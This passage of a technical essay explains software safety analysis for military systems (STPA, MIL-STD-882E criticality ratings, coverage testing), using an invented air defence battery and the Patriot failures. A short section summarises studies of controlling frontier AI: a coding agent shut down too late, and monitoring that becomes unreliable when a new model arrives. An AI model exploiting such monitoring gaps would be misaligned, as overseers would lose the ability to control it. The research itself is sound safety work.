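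Next, engineers draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. A controller can be a person, a computer or a headquarters. It sends control actions down to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. It chooses those actions using its process model, which is its picture of what is happening.

The third step is to search for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

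- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. The proof covers only the types, so engineers still have to identify the circumstances in which each would be dangerous. They have to describe the real situation rather than what the controller believes, because a false belief is a cause, and they look for causes later.

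In the last step of STPA, engineers write causal scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switched off the thruster in mid-air because it registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as a touchdown. Beginners can get stuck at this step. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

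Engineers using STPA assume the worst case, so they record an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, whereas in a fault tree the safeguard would lower the calculated probability of the hazard. STPA produces no probabilities, so a team working under MIL-STD-882E needs another method to place each hazard in the risk matrix.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, and they refer readers to MIT's own STPA workshops for some of the comparisons. Their claim is more plausible for software and human error, which the older methods handle badly, than for mechanical failures such as a worn-out valve.

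### STPA on the example battery

The two losses that matter most for the hypothetical battery are the death of friendly or civilian aircrew and death or damage at the airfield. The corresponding hazards are that the battery engages an aircraft that is not attacking (H1) and that it fails to engage an attacking missile or drone it could still stop (H2).

Suppose a headquarters above the battery can order it to hold fire. The operator can approve firing, and the computer passes the approval to the launcher. In the control structure, the network is part of the operator's feedback because it issues no commands. But the console prompts the operator only about tracks the network labels hostile, so the network also determines which tracks the operator judges. The diagram also shows that no one has a command to abort the missile after launch.

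| Command | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve firing | Given when dangerous | The operator approves firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft | H1 |
| Approve firing | Not given | The operator does not approve firing at a missile heading for the airfield | H2 |
| Approve firing | Too late | The operator approves when the missile is too close to intercept | H2 |
| Hold fire | Continues too long | Headquarters keeps the order in force after friendly aircraft have left, while a missile approaches | H2 |
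| Hold fire | Stops too soon | Headquarters lifts the order while a friendly aircraft is still in range | H1 |

Reversing the top row gives the constraint that the operator must not approve firing at friendly aircraft, which engineers cannot build into the system. The causal scenarios lead to more useful constraints. In one scenario, the battery has not loaded the current IFF codes, so it cannot query a friendly helicopter properly. The IFF software reports "no reply", as it would for an aircraft that ignored a valid query. Although each program meets its specification, the network treats the missing reply as a sign of hostility, and the operator sees only the resulting label.

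This scenario leads to a requirement that the IFF software distinguish between an aircraft that did not reply and one that the battery could not interrogate. In the second case, the computer must block firing unless another source, such as headquarters' radar picture, rules out a friendly aircraft. The requirement creates a new danger, since a battery with no codes and no link to headquarters could not defend the airfield. The engineers might exempt tracks that move faster than any friendly aircraft, but they would then have to analyse the exemption.

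The unsafe action of approving too late can be turned into a numerical requirement. Suppose an attacking missile flies at 300 metres per second and must be intercepted at least two kilometres from the airfield. If the operator takes ten seconds to approve and the interceptor then needs eight seconds to reach the missile, the missile covers 5.4 kilometres in those 18 seconds. The console must therefore prompt the operator while the missile is at least 7.4 kilometres from the airfield.

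The network has to label the track before then. It could probably label tracks more accurately if it observed them for longer, so the deadline that protects the airfield also makes the network more likely to mislabel friendly aircraft. Separate studies of the network and the launcher could easily miss this conflict.

A safe command can also fail to take effect. The operator might approve a launch in the last half-second of the ten-second window, and the approval might reach the computer just after the window closes. The computer would discard it, but the operator would still expect a launch. The console therefore needs to show whether the computer has accepted an approval.

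### The Patriot accident analysis

McCarthy applied CAST, the companion method for past accidents, in an MIT master's thesis that Leveson supervised. The thesis covers only the Tornado shootdown. McCarthy traced the control structure from the aircraft and the Patriot battery up to the combined headquarters in Qatar, looking for missing controls and false beliefs at each level.

A search for broken parts would have found little beyond the Tornado's transponder. McCarthy found that several people could have discovered the fault before the Tornado came within range of the Patriot. The ground crew had tested only Mode 4. A British air defence unit normally checked each aircraft's replies just after take-off, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. There is no record of anyone checking later in the mission.

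Even without a data link, the Patriot battery's battalion headquarters could have passed on narrower classification criteria by voice, and the crew could have typed them in. But voice relay was too slow to help the crew identify an aircraft in the minute they had. Someone had also decided to let the battery operate in this state because nearby troops needed protection from missiles. Higher in the chain of command, the air and land commands coordinated poorly even though they had liaison staff at each other's headquarters.

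McCarthy also noticed that if a ground crew loads the wrong codes into an aircraft, the aircraft will still pass a ground test that uses the same codes. McCarthy recommends checking the codes against an independent source, and having controllers query each aircraft again whenever they hand it over to a new authority.

The British board of inquiry had already listed most of the battery's problems without using CAST. The thesis mainly adds the missed checks and the responsibilities of the higher headquarters. McCarthy worked from published summaries, so some of the reasoning about what commanders believed is guesswork, as McCarthy acknowledges in places. McCarthy also had hindsight, whereas engineers using STPA on a new weapon have to imagine conditions like the dead transponder, the missing link and the descending jet before they cause an accident.

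### Learned components

The US Navy began testing these methods on machine learning several years ago. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes a trial on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to the same person at the same moment. Much like guided missiles, the robots follow GPS waypoints until they are close, and then a neural network recognises the recipient and guides them in. Delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap.

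Functional hazard analysis worked as usual, because a wrong delivery is just as severe, and the software has the same control over it, when the function is trained rather than hand-written. Engineers had difficulty when they looked for causes inside the subsystems. The most safety-critical software requires code analysis, which reveals little about a trained network. Testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems.

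The Navy team therefore recommended that developers first show that ordinary code could not do the job, and also document whether a person or a conventional program could check the learned function. Engineers would then look for causes using two sets of questions. The first is about interfaces, such as whether the training data included corruption similar to that in a message reaching the algorithm. The second is about whether the training data, which may come from simulations, matches the conditions of real use. For the fictional battery, engineers would ask what label the network gives when an IFF reply arrives garbled, and whether the recordings contain any garbled replies.

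These questions are sensible, but the team published them while it was still building its invented system, so the trial did not test whether asking them reveals hazards that engineers would otherwise miss.

Research funded by the US Army has since adapted STPA. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a simulated delivery drone whose network had learned to fly by trial and error. They defined losses and hazards in the normal way, but they could not draw a useful control structure inside the drone because a single network turned sensor readings directly into movements. It had no separate navigation and avoidance programs whose commands engineers could list. They instead divided the flight into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and ran experiments to find unsafe actions in each.

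The drone got past a single tree on every run in still air. Its success rate was 95 percent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. With three trees together and no wind, the rate was 90 percent. The team traced most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. It could link them to wind and obstacles but could not fully explain why the network chose those manoeuvres, and it warned that the method may miss rare cases.

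The team judged the drone safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, which was generous because one run in 20 failed at that speed. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres. The team had used STPA to identify this hazard and had set out to prevent it, but did not apply its own limit when it judged the drone safe.

The invented battery is easier to analyse than the drone because its network has one narrow job, with conventional software and an operator around it. The losses, the control structure and the interfaces all carry over, and they can also improve the network's specification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how engineers derive requirements for a learned component from the ways it could contribute to each system hazard. For the battery, a requirement based on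 H1 would replace the contract's overall accuracy figure with a limit on how often the network labels a friendly helicopter with a dead transponder as hostile.

Finding the cause of an error is much harder with the network than with a written rule. An engineer can trace the danger in the rule about unanswered IFF queries to one line of the specification and change that line. With the network, the engineer can find, for example, that it labels low, slow helicopters hostile, but not what in the training data causes this.

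### General-purpose AI

The battery's network has unlimited possible inputs but only three possible outputs. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can write almost any text or code, so engineers cannot list everything it might do. If the makers of the fictional battery added an assistant that described each track to the operator in plain English, a functional hazard analysis could include "describe the track" but not every description the assistant might give. A description might also mislead the operator even if every statement in it were true.

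AI companies have been slow to adopt methods like these. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading developers had all published safety frameworks, but none had described in detail a structured way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an AI system and concluded that STPA can find causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss.

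Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, inside a typical AI company. They rejected fault trees because control could be lost gradually without a clear triggering failure, and FMEA because it examines parts one at a time. They also ruled out calculating the overall risk because no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there are no data to base the calculation on.

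The STPA covered the commands that pass between the safety staff, the software engineers, the agent and the company's code, so it did not require listing everything the agent might write. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff shut the agent down too late because the warning was delayed or the approval procedure took too long. This is the same type of error as late launch approval in the battery, and engineers can address it without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

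The team used two related methods alongside STPA. One showed that the companies' published frameworks named someone who could expand an AI system's use but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. The other showed that a new model could suddenly make existing monitoring unreliable, because the company had tuned the monitoring to the previous model. That method normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, an assumption the team had to drop for the agent.

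Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents, so they could not confirm that any of these hazards occurs in practice. They did not rank the hazards, and they noted that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards. A weapon program could start from such a list, but MIL-STD-882E would require the program to rate every hazard before anyone accepted the risk.

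Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to suggest causal scenarios, which raises the question of how far engineers can trust such a tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI hazard analysis tool whose developers applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that it could fail to log a request to the model, send out a report with unresolved errors, or produce a skewed analysis after someone tampered with the system description. They turned these hazards into rules and linked each one to a specific check in the tool's code. These checks make the tool's work easier to audit, but even a complete log will not include a hazard that neither the model nor the engineers identified. Carlucci and colleagues advise readers to treat the scenarios from their study as candidates rather than a complete list.

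## Setting the level of rigour

Hazard analysis gives a weapon program a list of software functions that could contribute to a mishap. Few programs have the resources to examine every function equally closely, so MIL-STD-882E assigns each one a level of rigour, the set of analysis and test tasks that engineers must perform on it. The level depends on the severity of the possible mishap and on how much control the software has over it.

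### Control in place of probability

The Department of Defense regards the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), the services' shared guide to applying the standard, therefore does not require a probability for a software cause. The hazard as a whole still has a probability, and engineers consider how the software might raise it.

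Engineers can judge how much control the software will have from the design, before anyone writes the code. The rating shows where a fault would matter most but not how likely one is, and the standard warns against treating it as an assessment of risk. Software with the most demanding rating may be acceptable once engineers have enough evidence about it.

The evidence mainly gives confidence that the software will perform as specified. Patriot's error was in its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, so the code could have passed a thorough review, and only requirements analysis could have found the error.

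### The five control categories

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and nobody and nothing else can detect a problem and safely step in |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent or limit a mishap |
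| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and neither supplies nor carries safety information |

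The category names are easily confused with the terms in Directive 3000.09, where "semi-autonomous" describes a weapon whose operator selects the targets. Here it describes a single software function, so a semi-autonomous weapon can contain category 1 software. In the invented air defence battery, for example, nobody can abort a missile after launch, so the program that steers it would probably belong in category 1.

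Under the joint guide, engineers rate a function's severity by its worst possible failure, without counting any safeguards. Safeguards affect only the control category, so a team that wants a less demanding rating has to argue for a change in that category.

The matrix combines the two ratings into a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
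|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has its own minimum tasks, and its own risk level for programs that do not complete them:

| Index | Required tasks | Risk recorded if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
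| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | None |

A program can field a weapon without finishing the tasks. The program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk listed in the last column.

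The joint guide breaks these short descriptions into detailed tasks and names who is responsible for each. Some tasks apply more widely than the standard's table suggests. For example, engineers must trace safety requirements to hazards even at index 4. The customer and contractor can agree to drop tasks. In the guide's example, a program with a tight schedule and an unusually large number of requirements reviews only the requirements linked to catastrophic or critical mishaps.

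Civil aviation also matches the amount of work to the danger. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. It does not separately rate how much control the software has. Engineers consider independent backups and the pilots' ability to cope when they assess the whole aircraft, before the software team receives its level. The civil severity scale also distinguishes a failure that could kill a few people from one that could destroy an airliner, which MIL-STD-882E does not.

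### Two ratings for the example battery

A wrong label from the invented battery's neural network has catastrophic severity, but the network's control category is open to argument.

One team might rate the network semi-autonomous because, when a missile approaches, the console displays the network's label and the operator has ten seconds to approve firing. This fits the part of category 2 that covers displayed information requiring immediate action, and the matrix gives index 1.

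Another team might point out that the network cannot fire the battery itself, because a person approves each shot. If that person does nothing, the battery does not fire at the friendly aircraft. This team would classify the network as influential, and the matrix would give index 3.

| | Rated semi-autonomous | Rated influential |
|---|---|---|
| Software criticality index | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Requirements and architecture |
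| Testing | In-depth safety testing | In-depth safety testing |
| Risk if tasks are missing | High | Medium |
| Users' representative must agree to that risk | Yes | No |

The second team has halved the list of things to analyse without changing the battery.

Its argument covers only fratricide. The network can also label an incoming missile friendly, and the airfield's survival then depends on the operator acting without a prompt from the console. Category 4 does not fit, because it is for software that does not require the operator to act to avoid a mishap.

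The standard's definitions also rule out classing software as influential when a mishap could be catastrophic. Influential software supplies "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. Information that could get an aircrew killed is "safety-critical". Nagy and Sivapragasam likewise conclude that category 3 is the safest available when software supplies safety-critical information and its failure could be catastrophic. But the matrix still has an entry for influential software and a catastrophic mishap, so a team that skips the definitions will find an index for that combination.

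The designers could try to earn category 3, which would give index 2 and remove only the requirement for code analysis. To qualify, they would need redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard. The existing interlock works only inside friendly air corridors, so they might add a second one that covers any aircraft headquarters has identified as friendly. To catch missiles that the network mislabels, they might add a simple alarm for any fast track heading towards the airfield, whatever its label.

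### What ten seconds of approval is worth

An operator who can spot a wrong label makes the battery safer, and MIL-STD-882E allows for this. An optional appendix explains how to rate the risk from a software defect that engineers find during the required tasks. They count the independent interlocks and human actions that still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is serious if one remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain.

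By this count, a false hostile label inside the corridor is a medium risk, because the interlock and the operator both remain. Outside the corridor, only the operator remains, so the risk is serious. But the appendix also rates a defect high if no independent interlock remains, which is the case here too, and it does not specify which rating applies.

Other military engineers give human safeguards less credit. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets local rules for an Air Force test organisation, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. A team that relies on human action as a major safeguard cannot rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which MIL-STD-882E calls "occasional". The standard's matrix rates a catastrophic mishap at that level as a high risk. Under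 such a rule, the battery's designers could not use the operator's approval to justify rating fratricide as remote.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for the battery, because they come from rules for test facilities and the battery's crew could be under attack. An error rate also means little if the operator has no way to recognise the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had six times as long as the battery's operator and still did not recognise the error. More time would help the battery's operator only if he or she had something else to check, such as the radar picture from headquarters.

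The standard gives little guidance on how much time is enough. A note to category 2 in the 2012 text assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and may have too little. The intended meaning is presumably the reverse. Either way, designers need to know how long a crew takes to judge a track properly, and they can find out only by testing crews.

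A ten-second operator approval does not justify the drop from index 1 to index 3. The operator could help justify index 2 if given a separate source of information and if the extra safeguards are in place. Without them, the team should rate the network as if its label determined whether the battery fires.

### Tasks that a network cannot complete

Engineers can rate a function's severity and control without knowing how its software works, so this part of the procedure carries over easily to AI.

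The tasks do not carry over so easily, because they assume that engineers can understand what they are analysing. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full index 1 tasks would probably be impossible to perform on a learned component. Design analysis has the same problem as code analysis, because a diagram of the battery network's layers does not show which features of a track make the network classify it as hostile.

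Under the standard, software with unfinished index 1 tasks is high risk. A team that honestly rates the battery's network at index 1 would therefore have to record it as high risk, however well it performs in tests, unless the reviewers approve other tasks in place of code analysis. A senior official could accept the risk, but program managers would rather not ask for that approval.

Rating the network "influential" removes the problem, because index 3 omits the design and code analysis that the network cannot pass. This gives programs a strong reason to describe the operator as a safeguard. The honest remedy is a real check by a person or conventional software, but it looks much the same on paper, so reviewers have to ask whether the check could catch a wrong label.

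The alternative is to write new tasks for learned components. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes a separate AI development plan based on questions for the developer. The developer must justify the AI's level of autonomy, including why a lower level would not be enough. If few checks are possible, the developer describes the expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether an outside body will review it. Nagy calls training data the "Achilles heel" of buying AI-based systems because there was no official guidance on how much is enough or how good it must be.

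Nagy's questions suit the battery well. One concerns approximation in the training data, such as recording many different altitudes as "high". A network trained on such data could not learn to tell a descending jet from a missile by its exact height. Another is whether the data represents every class the network must recognise. Checking this should reveal a shortage of helicopter examples.

The weakness is that many of the questions have no pass mark. When asked whether an outside body will review the data, a developer can complete the task by answering "no" and giving a reason. Code analysis has clearer stopping points, such as testing every decision in the program.

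*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a fuller version of Nagy's scheme, with fourteen tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The confidence a program needs determines which tasks apply. Green also describes a January 2021 Air Force draft of MIL-STD-882F, which was to give AI its own criticality matrix and index. Both were unfinished.

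The invented battery's frozen network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but it is still unreadable. The older standard's premise that software is deterministic is therefore not the main difficulty with the battery, although the draft's cover letter gave that premise as the problem.

### The Army's adapted assessment and later guidance

The Army has tried to adapt its own rules while the standard is under revision. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the approach of the safety office at the Aviation and Missile Command, which helps certify equipment for materiel release. The office had begun to update its software safety regulation, including the criteria for judging how much control software has and for setting the level of rigour.

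Mutuel sorts AI by how it shares work with people:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Augments a person's abilities |
| 1B | Helps a person make decisions |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person |
| 3A | Decides or acts, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides or acts, and nobody can override it |

The office expected to receive systems up to level 3A for release. The hypothetical battery's network would probably be level 1B, or level 3A if the commander switched to a mode that fires unless the operator objects. But the levels don't account for how long the operator has to decide or what else the operator can see. Two teams could disagree about the levels for the same reasons they disagree about the control categories.

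The more useful part of the briefing follows an AI system from its data to its use in the field and shows where safety work is missing. Engineers need to identify hazards in the data, check that training covers safety-relevant situations, limit "pruning" (Mutuel's term for choosing the final model), and keep training separate from testing. The command that receives the system has to monitor it and report problems. These steps could replace some of the code analysis because they cover how developers produced the network.

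The briefing outlines new rules but does not assign these steps to particular indices, so the battery's team could not use it to decide how much work is enough. The Army does not appear to have published a finished version of the regulation.

Later guidance from other services has mostly tried to keep AI out of the most critical roles. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) tells developers to reduce the criticality of AI components through design as far as practicable, for example by adding conventional safety monitors. It concedes that nobody can yet prescribe how to solve the problems of verifying AI without such design changes.

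The British guidance also suggests that when AI replaces a person or an older program, developers may be able to show that overall performance is at least as good as before. The guidance covers aircraft and air traffic equipment, so it would not apply to the battery, but the same comparison would be informative there. The designers would first need to know how often trained crews mislabel friendly aircraft.

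The Arnold complex's May 2026 rules still use the five control categories from MIL-STD-882E, relabelled A to E. They are stricter about unfinished work because they class the standard's "serious" software risk as high. So at Arnold, a learned component with index 2 and incomplete design analysis would carry the same risk level as one with index 1.

### Advisers and general-purpose agents

An adviser model gives recommendations but controls no hardware. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* explicitly covers AI in decision-support tools, including tools that propose courses of action or divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces. Under MIL-STD-882E, such a model might seem to fall into the "Influential" software control category by definition, because a person makes every decision.

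The rating should depend on how people use the advice. If the invented battery's operator relies on a language model's description of each track to decide within ten seconds, the model belongs in category 2 with the network, and its index is 1. The same model might help a headquarters plan friendly air corridors a day ahead. A bad corridor could also kill an aircrew, but staff would have time to check the plan against other sources. With enough independent checks, the planning function could be in category 3, with an index of 2.

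One model can therefore need several ratings, and a good result in planning would not justify trusting it at the console. The user might also change the model's function. An operator who starts asking the planning model about live tracks has moved it from category 3 to category 2 without an engineer reviewing the change.

A general-purpose agent, which can run software and send commands as well as give advice, is harder to rate because its functions are not fixed. MIL-STD-882E predates such agents, but the joint guide has an instruction for ordinary software that is useful here. Engineers should list the functions a system's documents describe and any others they think it has, and keep a separate list of things it must never do. For each item on the second list, they must show that the system lacks the ability or that an interlock prevents it.

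Engineers would rate an agent by the most dangerous command its connections allow, whatever its instructions. An agent that can command the battery's launcher, with nothing able to stop it, is in category 1 even if its makers intended it only to write maintenance reports. Cutting the connection would remove that command, but the agent might still be able to edit the IFF software or the table of friendly corridors. Each of these less direct routes to a mishap needs its own rating. Engineers would have to repeat the ratings whenever someone gave the agent a new tool.

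## Verifying written code and learned models

Engineers have well-established ways to do the required analysis and testing on written code, and civil aviation has the most detailed rules. Several of these checks reveal little about a neural network, and researchers and standards bodies are still working on replacements.

### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Engineers establish traceability by numbering every requirement and recording which part of the design meets it, which lines of code implement it and which tests check the result. Suppose one requirement for the invented air defence battery is that the computer must discard any approval that arrives more than ten seconds after the prompt. The trace leads from that requirement to a timing module, then to a few lines of code that compare two times, and then to tests in which the approval arrives after 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 seconds.

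Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements. If a block of code matches no requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement down or the code should not be there. In a launcher, the unexplained block might be an old test routine that fires without approval.

A second engineer then reviews the code against its requirements. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it. The tool can find a possible division by zero, or a value the program reads before setting it, on paths testers might never try. Neither check shows whether the requirements are right, so the fictional battery's rule about unanswered IFF queries would pass both.

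### Structural coverage

Tests that check every requirement can still leave some code unexecuted, so engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, requires more coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

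Suppose the designers of the invented battery let headquarters override the interlock that blocks launches inside friendly air corridors. The battery may now launch only if the operator has approved (A), and either the track is outside every corridor (B) or headquarters has confirmed that it is hostile (C). The programmer writes this as "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: operator approved | B: outside corridors | C: headquarters confirmed | Launch allowed |
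|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different results, so A affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

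Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B. They would both pass even if the programmer had inverted the headquarters check, so that the computer treated a missing confirmation as a confirmation. Test 3 would catch the error, because the computer would allow a launch inside a friendly corridor.

MC/DC can still miss a serious fault. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the software can launch a missile on a confirmation from headquarters without the operator's approval. All four tests still give the expected results and achieve MC/DC on the faulty code. Only a test with that confirmation and no approval would expose the fault, and a tester who started from the requirement "never launch without approval" would probably try it. Engineers should therefore write tests from the requirements and use coverage to find out what those tests missed.

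Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers said MC/DC was difficult and exorbitantly expensive. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to a shortage of published information. A longer guide, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), had authors from NASA, Boeing, the US aviation regulator and the electronics company Rockwell Collins.

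Airlines' safety record suggests that the effort is worthwhile. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But that claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified.

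### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

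When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and continued to track it.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. The natural way is to multiply by 0.1, but 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its digits repeat for ever, as those of one third do in decimal: 0.000110011001100…

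The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, so it had to cut the digits off. The GAO does not give the binary arithmetic, but its figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, presumably because the other bit recorded the sign:

0.00011001100110011001100 (binary) = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.099999905

Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error after that time was about 0.34 seconds. The GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

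| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift nearer 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for Patriot to track a Scud, because tracking failed once the gate had shifted by half its size. That happened after about 20 hours of continuous running, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100.

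A clock error that is the same throughout the calculation should not affect the prediction, because it cancels when the computer subtracts one time from another. The shift implies that another part of the calculation used a more accurate time, although the GAO does not identify which part.

The error was harmless in the conditions Patriot's designers had assumed. They expected the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the clock would be about 0.014 seconds slow, and an aircraft at that speed would travel only nine metres in 0.014 seconds. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast.

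Full structural coverage would not have revealed the problem, because the conversion code ran every time the computer calculated a time and was nearly exact in a short test. To find the fault, someone had to run the system for days or ask how long it would run in war. Engineers have to state the operating conditions they have assured a system for, meaning the environment, threats, traffic and duration of use. Anyone who changes those conditions needs to check the software again.

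The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, while US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared shutting the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, but they still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli figure to calculate when tracking would fail, although the calculation is simple. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant.

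The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show a tape arriving in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so the last delay may have been inside the country. Even without the tape, a warning to restart the computer every eight hours would probably have been enough to keep the Scud inside the range gate, because restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

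### What changes with a neural network

The written code in a neural network is short and simple. It makes each of the network's units, called neurons, multiply its inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results, and typically output zero if the total is negative. Engineers can trace and review this code, but the same code can label aircraft or recognise faces, depending on the weights.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck by the joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the resulting gap in traceability. People design conventional software for other people to understand, and its source code traces to functional requirements. A training program produces a neural network's detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to functional requirements.

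In the invented battery, a single weight might affect the labels of helicopters, airliners and missiles at once. An engineer therefore cannot link the weight to a particular requirement, or predict which requirement the system would meet less well if the value changed from 0.31 to 0.32. For the same reason, an engineer cannot trace backwards to find weights that cause unrequested behaviour, as they can to find unrequested code.

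Structural coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network. One recorded track passes through every layer and runs almost every statement, so a single test can reach full statement coverage even if the network labels the track incorrectly. Testers could set a harder target by treating each neuron as a decision and requiring some tests in which it outputs zero and others in which it outputs a positive number. But individual neurons have no requirements of their own, so testers could still check only the final label.

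In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) list 31 possible root causes of failure in a system that uses AI. Eleven concern the training data or how developers checked it, and only four concern the learning algorithm. Nagy and Miller suggest involving a person to avoid code checks, much as the invented battery's team could by rating its network "influential".

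Nagy and Miller ask whether the person can observe the function, predict what it will do and direct it. The battery's operator can see the label and refuse to fire, but cannot predict when the label will be wrong.

### Specifications for training data

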